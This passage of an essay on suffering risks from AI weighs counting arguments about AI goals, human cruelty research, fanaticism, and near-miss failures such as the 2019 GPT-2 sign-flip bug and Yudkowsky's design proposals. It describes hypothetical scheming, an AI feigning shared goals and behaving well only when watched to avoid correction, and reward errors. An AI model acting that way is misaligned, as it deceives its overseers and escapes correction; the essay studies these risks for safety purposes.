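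But 200 bits is a plausible figure only if the AI's goal has to define a human being from scratch. An AI trained on human writing already has a detailed model of people, and its goal could refer to them almost as briefly as a word does. Even singling out one person among 8 billion takes only 33 bits. Developers also deliberately give AIs goals that involve people, so there is no reason to treat their appearance in a goal as a coincidence. The rarity argument is still somewhat reassuring about suffering on the scale of an s-risk, because tormenting the present population would reach that scale only if the AI also copied its victims or kept them alive for an extremely long time.

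### Does counting goals tell us anything?

The fourth premise, that failed training produces a random goal, is the weakest. Training adjusts a neural network in small steps to do better on tasks that developers choose for a purpose. Bostrom himself denies that orthogonality makes an AI's goals unpredictable. He points out that we could predict them from what competent designers intend, or from the original person if somebody creates an AI by copying a human brain. A copy of a sadist's brain might well be sadistic, even if the sadist's wishes would take many bits to describe.

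*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) makes the sharpest criticism of arguments of this form. It responds to an argument for expecting AIs to scheme, which means pretending to share human goals while secretly pursuing others. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, had argued that very many goals could motivate an AI to scheme, while an honest AI needs fairly specific goals to do well in training. If there are more possible schemers than possible honest AIs, training seems more likely to produce a schemer.

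Belrose and Pope reply with a parody of Carlsmith's argument. A network that has learned a task must answer new questions correctly, whereas one that has only memorised its examples can answer them in any way. There are therefore far more ways to memorise than to learn, and by Carlsmith's reasoning we should expect networks to memorise. In Belrose and Pope's example, however, networks learn to add four-digit numbers from 992 sums. There are 100 million possible sums, and a rule that gets those 992 right could give any answers to the rest. The number of such rules has more than 430 million digits, and the share of them that gets even half of the other sums right is too small for standard software to compute.

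An experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, cited by Belrose and Pope, shows that networks can represent the bad rules, so an inability to do so doesn't explain why ordinary training avoids them. The researchers rewarded networks for doing badly on questions outside the training examples. These networks scored nearly perfectly on the examples but below 53% on new questions, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training from the same starting material reached 98.5%, even though it passed close to many of the bad networks on the way.

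Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them. The result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If we divide them into an AI wanting suffering and an AI not wanting it, the rule gives each a probability of one half, which is absurd.

Their criticism applies equally to the rarity argument. If the large number of selfish or alien goals is no evidence that AIs will have such goals, then neither is the small number of cruel goals evidence that AIs won't be cruel. Anyone who uses Belrose and Pope's essay to dismiss fears of scheming therefore needs another reason to think sadistic AI is improbable.

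Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in the discussion of the essay that counting and simplicity are "two sides of the same coin". A simple rule leaves more of a network free to vary, so more networks implement it. Suppose a network can store 1,000 bits, a table of memorised sums takes up 600, and a general method for addition takes up 100. There are then 2^400 ways to fill the remaining space in a network that memorises and 2^900 in one that uses the general method, so counting networks correctly predicts that training will find the general method. On this view, the parody fails because it counts rules instead of the networks that implement them, and a simplicity prior over goals would avoid the mistake.

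Real training may not follow such a prior. Belrose agrees that neural networks favour simple functions in some sense, but she would be "shocked" if that sense had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. If she is right, we can't estimate k from the length of a program for wanting suffering.

Even program length depends on the programming language. The only guarantee is that switching languages changes every length by at most some constant number of bits. This hardly matters for descriptions millions of bits long, but in Case A the whole comparison depends on 20 bits, and a language with a short word for suffering could shorten a program by that many.

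*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle in geometry. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and someone draws a random straight line between two points on the edge. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if they choose its two endpoints at random, 1/2 if they choose its distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if they choose its midpoint at random from inside the circle. Without knowing how they draw the line, we have no reason to prefer any of these answers. Similarly, an AI's chance of wanting suffering depends on the process that produces its goals.

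One participant in the discussion of that essay replied that some descriptions are still more natural than others. He imagined an AI whose goal is a random string of bits, with shorter strings more likely, and offered to bet at odds of 999,999 to 1 that it would not devote itself to building anime characters, since getting an AI that did would require putting a lot of specific information into the prior. The essay's author agreed with the gist but replied that hardly any of the possible DNA sequences for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produced legs easily. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but gives it less weight the further the counting is from how developers train AIs.

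Experiments also suggest that failed training tends to produce goals related to the intended one. A participant in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay cited a 2023 experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which an AI was trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training games corrected this. Going right was a mistake, but closely related to the task. If an AI failed to learn compassion in a similar way, it might well end up with another goal that involved people and their feelings, and the rarity of such goals among all possible ones would offer little protection.

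Byrnes thinks that a much more capable AI could behave differently. If it understood that it was in training, it could give the right answers in pursuit of almost any goal, including a cruel one, and no one could infer its goal from its good performance. Training could not directly remove a strange goal, so the prior over goals would matter more. He agrees that counting provides negligible evidence for disaster if this sort of scheming is unlikely for other reasons.

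### What is left of the rarity argument

The orthogonality thesis still holds, since it does not depend on counting. It is also still true that a goal of more suffering must pick out suffering and give it positive weight, however we describe the goal. Something must cause an AI to acquire both features, whereas an AI will be indifferent to suffering unless something in its training makes it care. This is a good reason to think that indifferent AIs are more likely than cruel ones when training misses its target by a wide margin, but it doesn't show how much more likely.

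The estimate of one in a million does not survive as a probability for real AIs. At best it describes those that get their goals by something like a random draw, and the chance of cruelty from more specific causes has to be added:

$$p_V \approx q \times 2^{-k} + \sum_j c_j$$

Here q is the chance that an AI with a random goal takes control, and each c_j is the chance that a suffering-valuing AI takes control because of one cause, such as a cruel owner, a reversed sign or training that rewards spite. The causes should not overlap, or the sum would count some cases twice. If k is 20, the first term is at most about one in a million. A single cause with a 1 in 10,000 chance would contribute at least a hundred times as much, and the total would barely change if k were 200.

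## How common is the wish that others suffer among humans?

Even if the goal of increasing suffering is rare among all possible goals, an AI could get it from a cruel owner or by resembling humans. The cruelty in ordinary people is the best available guide to how much cruelty a humanlike mind might have.

Some people want others to suffer regardless of what those others have done, but many more want suffering for people they think deserve it. The two wishes need separate estimates because they differ in how common they are and in how many people each is directed at.

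### Cruelty towards people who have done nothing

In *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (2013), Buckels, Jones and Paulhus tested for cruelty by asking 71 ordinary volunteers to choose among four unpleasant jobs: killing bugs in a modified coffee grinder, helping someone else kill them, cleaning dirty toilets, or enduring the pain of ice water. The bugs had names, such as Muffin, and a hidden barrier kept them safe. Nineteen people chose to kill, 19 to help, 24 to clean toilets, and nine to endure the ice water. Those who scored higher on a sadism questionnaire were more likely to choose to kill bugs.

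This is weak evidence of a wish for suffering, because the bugs would have died quickly and a squeamish person might prefer the grinder to a dirty toilet. The second experiment is stronger evidence. Participants could blast loud noise at an innocent opponent who never hit back. When blasting was easy, sadism predicted who did it, but so did narcissism, psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness) and Machiavellianism (a taste for manipulating people). When participants had to do a dull task first to earn the chance, only sadism predicted it. Someone who works for the chance to hurt a stranger, and gains nothing else by it, is not merely indifferent, though the harm here was only a few seconds of noise.

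Economists have tested whether people will pay to make others poorer. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (2001), Zizzo and Oswald let players "burn" each other's winnings at a price of up to a quarter of the amount destroyed, and most players burned something. But they burned richer players more, and some players had been given an unfair advantage, so envy or a dislike of inequality could explain much of the burning. In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (2009), Abbink and Sadrieh removed the inequality by giving both players an endowment and letting each destroy some of the other's. When players didn't have to fear retaliation, they destroyed money in almost 40% of decisions.

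That figure is better evidence of spite than of sadism, because losing a few coins thwarts a person without causing much suffering. Players may also destroy money because the game gives them little else to do. Still, the experiments show that a large minority will harm a stranger who has done nothing to them when the harm is small and nobody can trace it.

Questionnaires have a related problem. One common sadism scale includes items about finding fist fights exciting and about humiliating others to keep them in line. A boxing fan could agree with the first without wanting anyone hurt, and a bully could agree with the second because humiliation gets others to obey. Clearer cases exist outside the laboratory. Some people send flashing images to strangers with epilepsy in the hope of causing a seizure, which is hard to explain without a wish for the victim to suffer. A few criminals kidnap and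 torture strangers. There is no reliable estimate of how many people have such wishes, but those who act on them in serious ways are plainly a very small minority.

Cruel traits also tend to occur together. In *The Psychology of Spite and the Measurement of Spitefulness* (2014), Marcus and colleagues asked 946 students and 297 other adults questions such as whether they would take a punch so that someone they disliked would get two. Spiteful people scored higher on aggression, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, and lower on guilt. In *The Dark Core of Personality* (2018), Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler found that nine traits, including sadism and spitefulness, share a common factor. They describe it as a tendency to put one's own interests first while disregarding, accepting or maliciously provoking harm to others.

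Two of the three attitudes in that description are forms of indifference. A person can score high on the common factor without wanting anyone to suffer, so counting people with dark traits would greatly overstate the number of sadists.

### The wish that wrongdoers suffer

In an experiment by Fehr and Gächter, *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), players in groups of four could each put money into a shared project or keep it and still benefit from what the others put in. Afterwards they could pay one unit to take three from another player. Nobody met the same players twice, so punishers could not profit from getting a freeloader to contribute more later. Even so, 84% of players punished somebody at least once, and about three-quarters of the punishments were by above-average contributors against below-average ones.

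These players might still have wanted to teach freeloaders a lesson for the benefit of whoever met them next. In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (2014), Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr separated this motive from a desire for the harm itself by letting people take money from someone who would never learn they had been punished. Hidden punishment cannot deter anybody, yet participants used it often, including those who had only watched the offence. By the earlier test, these people valued the harm and were not using it as a threat, though here too the harm was only a loss of money.

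People reason about prison in much the same way. In *The Roles of Retribution and Utility in Determining Punishment* (Carlsmith, 2006), participants chose which facts to learn about a crime before they set a sentence. They preferred facts about how much punishment the offender deserved over facts about whether a sentence would deter others or keep a dangerous person away from the public.

Few people want to hurt the innocent, but wanting some retribution is normal. Most people want it only for a small number of serious offenders, and they want the punishment to end. This desire becomes relevant to s-risks only in people who would punish more widely, punish without end, or both.

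### Belief in eternal punishment

Both limits can disappear in eternal punishment. Thomas Aquinas, perhaps Christianity's most influential theologian, wrote that the blessed in heaven "will rejoice in the punishment of the wicked", though their joy would be in God's justice and their own deliverance, not in the pain as such. This attitude is retributive, but a painless substitute would not satisfy it, because Aquinas saw the punishment as part of justice. In two traditional sayings of Muhammad, the damned outnumber the saved by 100 to 1 or even 1,000 to 1. Many Christians and Muslims reject such readings, and some Christian traditions hold that God will save everyone or that the damned cease to exist.

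*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 3,082 adults in six countries, of whom 1,084 met the criteria for inclusion. Respondents counted as wanting humans to create a hell only if they agreed that we should create one, if it did not exist, to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever, separately chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should be in unbearable pain, and thought that at least 1% of humanity deserves this. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% met all three conditions, compared with 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Most people in China are atheists or agnostics, so belief in a religious hell does not seem to be necessary for this wish.

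These numbers are probably too high as estimates of what people would do. The researchers dropped almost two-thirds of their respondents, and those who remained came from online panels that do not represent their countries. If the six countries contributed equally, each country's figure is based on about 180 people and has a margin of error of roughly five percentage points. Careless answers could also inflate the result. If the question about duration had ten options, someone clicking at random would meet all three conditions about 4% of the time. It is also easy to agree that hell should exist when nobody can create it. But even if nine in ten of these respondents didn't mean it, the rest would be around one adult in a hundred, a far larger share than those who torture strangers.

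The amount of suffering in a hell depends on whether its victims are drawn only from people alive today or from everyone who ever lives. One per cent of the people now alive is 80 million. If an AI kept them in agony for as long as a star could power it, and the star could support 10^25 minds, they would take up less than 10^-17 of its capacity. Over billions of years this would be an s-risk, but a negligible one compared with an AI that used all of the star's capacity for suffering. If 1% of everyone who ever lives were sent to hell instead, the number of victims would grow with the population, and a civilisation that spread across galaxies would use roughly 1% of its resources for torment. In the terms used earlier, f would rise from almost zero to about 0.01. A quarter of the survey's participants thought that at least 7% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever.

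No serious theologian appears to have proposed building a hell, and both religions leave that judgement to God. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that it might happen anyway if a believer wanted to make scripture come true, or if a flattering AI reshaped the world to match its owner's beliefs about it. These routes are speculative, but the secular route is less so, since officially atheist governments have run torture prisons for supposed traitors.

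### Do people pursue harm as an end?

The philosopher William MacAskill is more hopeful, arguing in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that people sometimes produce good things just because they are good but rarely produce bad things just because they are bad. In his view, even the worst atrocities were mostly means to other goals or side effects of pursuing them, and sadists may partly be trying to keep power or show their status. He concludes that "eutopia", the best possible future, is much more likely than its opposite, since people would want a future of blissful lives and he finds it hard to explain how a cosmos full of misery could come about.

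Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, accept that the wish that others suffer is rare, but argue that this doesn't make a terrible future unlikely, because harming is much easier than benefiting. Anyone with a car can kill a number of strangers by driving into a crowd, but hardly anyone can save as many on an ordinary day. Living bodies and societies need many parts to work together, so damaging one part can ruin the whole. People who favour themselves and their families will therefore do great harm to others as a means to their ends, as a side effect or by mistake. Technology has already produced weapons of mass destruction, but nothing that does a comparable amount of good at once.

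MacAskill's argument is persuasive about agents who want innocent people to suffer and recognise that this is bad. It is much less reassuring about retribution. Someone who builds a hell for the wicked thinks their suffering is good, so he is pursuing what he sees as good for its own sake. Even if the asymmetry between good and bad motives held perfectly, people could still pursue suffering as an end wherever they believed it was just. Persson and Savulescu touch on this when they observe that anger can grow into fury while gratitude has no equally intense form, which makes excessive revenge a real danger.

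Persson and Savulescu's main argument is about harm that nobody wants for its own sake, so it bears on indifference and gives little reason to expect optimised suffering. Wrecking a city is easy, but keeping 10^25 minds in agony requires power, constant upkeep and living victims. A system that produced misery on that scale would be complicated, and the misery would stop if it broke. Persson and Savulescu agree that a future deliberately made as bad as possible is exceedingly unlikely.

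Their argument may not apply to a very advanced civilisation. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* expects accidents and side effects to matter less as technology improves, because powerful agents will increasingly get the world they want. Deaths from infectious disease and starvation, for example, have fallen greatly since 1800. Deliberate harm could therefore become the main source of suffering, though it is a minor one now, and the essay considers it plausible that agential s-risks, including threats, make up most of the expected harm. But better technology prevents side effects only if someone cares enough to use it that way. People invested in preventing famine and disease because they were the victims, whereas an indifferent AI would have no such reason to spare the minds it simulated.

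### Malevolent people in power

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) argues that cruel people are more likely than others to gain power. If so, their share of the population understates their influence. Dictators with highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits took part in some of the greatest catastrophes in history. Hitler, Stalin and Mao are the usual examples. With access to transformative AI, or to computer copies of human brains, such people could cause s-risks.

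A handful of dictators is too small a sample to show how strongly psychopathic tendencies are linked to becoming a leader, especially when historians judge their personalities after the fact. Studies of ordinary leaders suggest the link is weak. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) pooled earlier research and found that people with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders (a correlation of about 0.07) and slightly worse at leading.

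A weak correlation between psychopathy and success at gaining power can matter more among the most powerful people. Suppose both traits follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.07. The one person in a million who gains the most power then has about a 2.4% chance of being in the most psychopathic 1% of the population, so psychopaths are over-represented by a factor of about 2.4. If the correlation were 0.3, which might be closer to the truth in a violent struggle for control of a state, the chance would be 19% and the factor 19. Correlations measured among managers may not hold for dictators, so the factor could be anywhere in this range or outside it.

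Sadism is only one of the traits Althaus and Baumann have in mind. A psychopath who feels nothing for his victims is indifferent to their suffering, and a Machiavellian who threatens them is using suffering as a tool. If people with these traits are over-represented, we should expect more suffering from indifference and threats as well as from cruelty. Althaus and Baumann therefore give a good reason to keep dangerous people away from powerful AI, but the effect on the share of suffering that comes from valuing it is smaller than readers might expect from the word "malevolent".

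A sadist may also want only a limited amount of suffering. He might want the pleasure of hurting particular people, and a few victims could satisfy him as much as a few trillion would. In the calculation, his f could be tiny even if he ruled the world.

### Fanaticism as a broader danger

Althaus later began to worry about ideological fanaticism as well. In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, he writes that fanatics may think it morally good to inflict extreme suffering on wrongdoers, and may count everyone who does not share their ideology as a wrongdoer. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* develops the idea and defines a fanatic by three features: absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and readiness to use any means, including violence.

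Fanaticism is a broader danger than sadism because people don't need an unusual personality to become fanatics. Many followers of murderous movements were ordinary people looking for meaning. The essay estimates, mainly from surveys about support for violence, that 500 million to a billion people hold fanatical views today, with the caveat that the number depends heavily on how fanaticism is defined. Fanatics may also have wider aims than sadists. A cruel but selfish man might accept a bribe to stop, while someone who thinks punishment is a sacred duty would refuse, and would want to punish the guilty everywhere.

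The historical record is of limited help because a movement that wants to exterminate a group does not necessarily want it to suffer. By the essay's count, fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, and fanatical actors were responsible for 69% of deaths in the mass violence it analysed. These figures count deaths and don't show how often the perpetrators valued suffering. By the test used for AIs, a regime that would have accepted a painless method of killing did not value the pain. Some regimes plainly inflicted more suffering than their aims required, but Stalin's police tortured prisoners largely to extract confessions.

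The count also leaves out deaths that nobody intended, including about 30 million in the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward and 25 to 30 million in famines in British India. It was designed to reveal intentions, so it can't show whether intended harm is larger than harm from neglect. A reader commenting on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* objected that confident and apparently rational ideologies kill too, citing the 500,000 to one million people killed in Indonesia in 1965–66 with Western encouragement. That is a fair criticism of the essay's focus, but it doesn't suggest that more people value suffering.

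Fanatics hold little power at present. The essay counts three states with clearly fanatical governments, Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, which together produce about 0.5% of the world's economic output. It fears a future in which such a regime keeps a small part of the universe permanently because nobody can afford to conquer it. Suppose there is a one in 10 chance that fanatics end up with 1% of all resources and spend 1% of that on punishment at close to the maximum intensity. The expected suffering is then

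$$0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 \times 1 = 10^{-5}$$

of the physical maximum. This equals the contribution of the AI devoted to suffering in Cases A and B. The inputs are again invented, but they show that fanatics would not have to win in order to matter.

In an online comment, Althaus gives another reason to expect fanaticism to become more important. Much of politics today is about how to reach goals that most people share, such as jobs and affordable goods. If technology makes those easy to provide, the remaining disagreements will be more about what people want for its own sake.

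### Would reflection remove the wish or entrench it?

Some philosophers hope that humanity will go through a "long reflection", a period of careful thought before it does anything irreversible. A related proposal for AI, called preference idealisation, is that an AI would do what its owner would want if he knew more and were more like the person he wished to be, instead of what he wants now.

This might help with many sadists. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports that many people with dark traits seem to know they have them and would like to be rid of them, though others regard empathy as weakness. Fanatics are a harder case because they may wish to be more devout and unyielding, and may reject the idea that learning more should change their minds. The essay imagines a theocratic ruler in 2040 who has had thousands of people tortured. To correct his beliefs, an AI would have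 to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless crimes. An AI that cared about his interests might spare him this and make the world fit his beliefs instead.

Knowing more could still reduce the number of victims. A wish for retribution usually combines a value, that the guilty should suffer, with beliefs about who is guilty. The Nazis' beliefs about Jews were false, and anyone who realized this would no longer have that reason to punish them, even if he still thought that real criminals deserve pain. Correcting such beliefs would lower f without changing the underlying value.

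There is some evidence that the value itself can weaken. *Free Will and Punishment* (Shariff and colleagues, 2014) found that people recommended milder punishment after reading arguments against free will or learning about the brain mechanisms behind behaviour. But *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow and colleagues, 2023) pooled many such experiments and found that the readings shifted beliefs about free will slightly and had little reliable effect on anything else. Reading a short text is also a poor model of years of reflection, so neither result is much evidence of what a thoughtful retributivist would eventually value.

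How much cruelty survives reflection probably depends on the procedure. Correcting someone's factual beliefs before asking what he wants would remove more cruelty than using his present values to judge which corrections are improvements. A fanatic with control of an AI would choose the second procedure, or skip reflection and lock in what he already believes, in which case the conclusions he would have reached after long reflection would have no effect.

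## Can an attempt to give AI human values produce the opposite by mistake?

A near miss is an attempt to give an AI human values that almost succeeds but causes great suffering because of the remaining error. An AI meant to look after people needs some account of what is good and bad for them, and a small error could make it use that account to harm them. A goal of making paperclips includes no such account. If an error reversed that goal, the AI would get rid of paperclips, and the universe contains very few of them.

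People sometimes make this kind of mistake with each other. In 2016, someone sent John Podesta, the chair of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, a fake security warning about his email account. An aide asked the campaign's IT staff about it, and one of them replied that the message was "legitimate". He said he had meant to type "illegitimate". The attackers got into the account. Tomasik, who tells the story on Reducing Suffering, points out that a correct reply or gibberish would have done no harm.

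### Two ways to miss narrowly

Tomasik calls his first case SignFlip. An AI contains a perfect copy of humanity's utility function V, a rule that scores every possible future by how good people would find it. Its developers tell it to maximise V, but a hardware fault or a slip in the code turns V into -V. The AI then looks for the future with the lowest score:

$$\arg\max_x\,[-V(x)] = \arg\min_x V(x)$$

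The AI would spread through the galaxies and fill them with torment. The more accurately V described human values, the worse this would be. If V included concern for insects, the AI would torment insects too. Tomasik calls the case a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would deal with most hardware faults, and separate teams could write V independently to catch human mistakes.

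The result of a flip depends on which future V ranks lowest:

| Intended goal | Goal after a sign flip |
|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible | As few paperclips as possible |
| As much happiness and as little suffering as possible | As much suffering and as little happiness as possible |
| As little suffering as possible | As much suffering as possible |
| As much happiness as possible, ignoring suffering | No happiness, which an empty universe would achieve |

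An AI that cared only about happiness would therefore be the safest of the last three if its sign flipped. But without a flip it would be indifferent to suffering, so building it this way would reduce the risk from agents that value suffering while adding to the risk from agents that ignore it.

Tomasik's second case, MisconfiguredMinds, is the AI mentioned earlier that fills space with depressed and anxious minds because its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong. Suffering isn't its goal, since it would build healthy brains instead if they fitted that idea equally well and took slightly fewer resources. By the test used for the simulated war, this suffering comes from indifference, while SignFlip produces an agent that values suffering.

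DiGiovanni classes a similar case as agential, because an AI with a flawed idea of happiness could intentionally create as many suffering minds as possible. This classification is right if the flaw is extreme. An AI whose idea of happiness fitted only agony would accept no painless substitute, so it would value suffering while calling it happiness. A slightly wrong idea of happiness would not make the AI value suffering.

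MisconfiguredMinds is milder than SignFlip but could add more to total expected suffering. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI like the one in MisconfiguredMinds has a 1 in 100 chance of taking control, and that it would use all available resources for minds that suffer at a hundredth of the maximum density. Its expected suffering is 10^-4 of the physical maximum, as much as a 1 in 10,000 chance of SignFlip would contribute. This is 200 times the contribution from indifference in Case A and a fifth of the contribution from indifference in Case B. Near misses could therefore increase the share of suffering that comes from indifference, even though their best-known example is an AI whose goal is to cause torment.

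Extending compassion to animals could also make MisconfiguredMinds worse. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so by Tomasik's rough estimate an AI could simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed for one human. If its makers had asked for happy animals of every kind, it might create 28 miserable cows in place of each miserable human.

### The sign error of 2019

A programming error once reversed the goal of a real AI, though a weak one. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe how they trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. Paid labellers judged sample continuations, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their judgements. GPT-2 then wrote about two million continuations and gradually changed to earn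 a higher score. The score had two parts:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}$$

Here x is the passage, y is the continuation, and r is the reward model's rating. The logarithm compares the continuation's probability under the model in training, π, with its probability under the original model, ρ. Subtracting it penalises the model for drifting from natural English, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model produced nonsense that the reward model rated highly, such as "easily easily easily!"

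A change to the code then introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the whole score. If k stands for the logarithm, the correct score is r - βk. Flipping its sign gives -r + βk, which rewards both unpleasant text and drifting away from English, and the model would usually end up writing gibberish. But the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the score became -r - βk, which rewards unpleasant text while still penalising bad English.

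The labellers' instructions told them to rate sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, even if its tone was cheerful. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the passage it was given was innocent. The researchers were asleep while this happened and noticed only when the training run had finished. They suggest letting any labeller stop a run, as a worker in a Toyota factory can stop the assembly line by pulling a cord.

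OpenAI has not published the faulty code. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, the script of a video about the incident, suggests that someone may have deleted a single minus sign, but this is a guess. One commenter on the script notes that the only actual harm was that some content moderators were annoyed. The model could only write a line or two of text at a time, and it could not stop the researchers from fixing the bug.

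The output that Ziegler and colleagues call "maximally bad" was a long way from the opposite of human values. The reward model had learned only what a group of labellers disliked in short pieces of fiction, and their judgements were inconsistent. In the tone task, two labellers who chose the best of four continuations agreed only 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Reversing the reward produced the kind of text that this model scored lowest. The incident is good evidence that a sign error can get past competent engineers and leave a model fluent, but it provides little evidence about whether such an error could create an AI that wants suffering.

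### Would a similar error survive today?

Participants in *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, an online discussion of the incident, gave very different estimates. One estimated a chance of less than one in a million that an AI trained from scratch on the reverse of its intended goal would kill everyone before anybody noticed, because in their experience such a system fails to learn. Another started at about 1 in 3,000 and came down to about 1 in 30,000, but still worried that developers might be negligent or that an important AI might learn faster than expected.

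These figures are guesses, and they are not estimates of SignFlip. The one-in-a-million figure assumes that the error has already happened, and it is about an AI that kills people, which need not involve prolonged suffering. It is also the lowest number the participant was willing to give, since they said they distrust very small probabilities.

The reasoning behind it does not apply well to today's systems. The same participant thought such a bug was possible if an AI was already very capable when it received its goal, but doubted that anyone would build AI that way. Language models are partly built that way, since developers first train them to predict enormous amounts of text and only then use rewards to shape their behavior. The researchers trained GPT-2 in this order, which is why it could write fluent text for a reversed reward instead of failing to learn.

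Even so, a complete reversal would probably not last long. Rewards change a model gradually, and a model rewarded for bad answers gives bad answers, so developers who read samples or run ordinary tests would see the problem early. A model that understood what was happening could try to behave well whenever people were looking, but it would have to distinguish those occasions from training, where only bad answers would earn a reward.

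A partial reversal would be harder to catch. Suppose a company trains a model with a hundred automatic graders, and the one covering a rare type of conversation has its scale upside down. The model could be harmful in those conversations and helpful nearly everywhere else. This might hurt some users, but it would be very different from an AI that aims to cause as much suffering as possible.

### Why some alignment work could increase the risk

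Tomasik compares near-miss risk to the Laffer curve in economics, on which a tax raises no money at a rate of 0% or 100% and the most somewhere in between. If nobody researched how to align AI with human values, AIs would pursue something like paperclips, and there would be no human values for an error to invert. If the research were perfect, no error would remain. Near-miss risk is close to zero at both ends and highest somewhere between them, so further research could raise or lower it, depending on which side of the peak we are on.

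A simple model shows what determines the position of the peak. Let x run from 0, for no alignment, to 1, for perfect alignment. Suppose the chance that an AI's goal concerns people's welfare is x, and the chance that a dangerous error remains is (1 - x)^n, where a larger n means that research removes the error sooner. Then

$$\text{near-miss risk} = x(1-x)^n, \qquad x_{\text{peak}} = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

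The risk peaks halfway along if n is 1, but only a tenth of the way along if n is 9, in which case nearly all further research reduces it. A reversed sign is easy to test for, so the peak for SignFlip probably comes early. A subtly wrong idea of happiness could last much longer, since philosophers don't agree on what happiness is. The same research might therefore make SignFlip less likely and MisconfiguredMinds more likely.

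The curve also leaves out every other source of suffering, so total risk could fall while near-miss risk rises. DiGiovanni sees benefits in alignment, because an uncontrolled AI might run vast numbers of computations that suffer. But he worries about near misses, and also that better alignment would help malevolent people control a powerful AI, and that an AI with ordinary human values might spread sentient life without making sure it was happy. He concludes that alignment work is unlikely to be robustly good for reducing s-risks. Tomasik thinks people worried about near misses would probably do better to study how to avoid them than to push for more or less alignment research in general.

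Tomasik also gives reasons to doubt that near-miss AIs are worse overall than paperclip maximisers. An AI like the one in MisconfiguredMinds might understand enough about human values to avoid the worst agony, such as torture or being eaten alive, whereas a paperclip maximiser would have no objection to simulating either. Some near-miss AIs might also misunderstand sentience so badly that they created far fewer minds than an AI with ordinary human values would. Both points concern milder near misses, and he accepts that SignFlip, or a more realistic error close to it, could be so devastating that near misses would be the greater danger even if such an error were very unlikely.

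Concern for others can also cause suffering even when no values have been reversed. Some Buddhists traditionally free captive animals as an act of mercy, so hunters trap birds to sell to people who will release them, then catch the birds again. Tomasik presumes that human concern for animals still prevents more suffering than it causes, but he thinks the balance could be different for a powerful AI that made a similar mistake.

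### Keeping an AI's goal far from its opposite

Yudkowsky's proposal never to represent human values in full, mentioned earlier in connection with rare goals, is part of a broader principle. *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017) argues that an AI's design should be far from any design that would produce a "hyperexistential" outcome, meaning one worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. Two designs are close if a simple change turns one into the other, as adding a single minus sign turns V into -V.

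Designers can't protect against ordinary catastrophes by keeping an AI's design far from any that would cause one, because any AI powerful enough to save the world is probably only a simple fault away from one that could destroy it. Yudkowsky compares this to a calculator that correctly adds 17 and 17 to get 34, which is very close to one that gets -34. People try to prevent that error rather than redesign the calculator. But he thinks it is feasible to keep an AI well away from goals that would lead to a world of torment, because most goals that would go badly for humanity would kill everyone instead.

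One apparent solution is a decoy. The full entry on Arbital, a website about AI alignment and other subjects, imagines giving the AI the goal

$$U = V + W$$

where W makes the worst possible event something harmless, such as the existence of a piece of paper with a particular meaningless code written on it. If the sign of U flipped, the AI would cover the universe with these pieces of paper and leave people's worst fears alone. Yudkowsky thinks this would fail, because the AI would realise that nobody would ever have a reason to write the code if its own goal did not mention it. The easiest way to prevent the supposed catastrophe would be to remove W from the goal of any successor it built. He suggests a decoy event that would happen anyway, but its weight would have to be small enough not to distract the AI from V. A decoy would also be useless if the error reversed V before the program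 added W.

Yudkowsky prefers an AI that performs limited tasks and avoids side effects its operators have not approved. Such an AI would not need a description of the worst possible world, because it would avoid that world along with every other large change. People training it with examples could label both death and fates worse than death as "bad". If an error then reversed its goals, the AI might seek out bad outcomes, but it would have no reason to prefer torture to a quick death. Yudkowsky admits that a learning system might still learn the distinction its trainers tried to leave out.

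A reader of the Arbital entry objects that an AI kept ignorant in this way would have no preference between human extinction and something worse. It would also refuse to help a severely ill person begging to die. The design would reduce the risk of an AI that wants suffering by making the AI partly indifferent to suffering. Another reader doubts that an AI can learn what people value without learning what they hate, since valuing freedom from pain means comparing it with pain.

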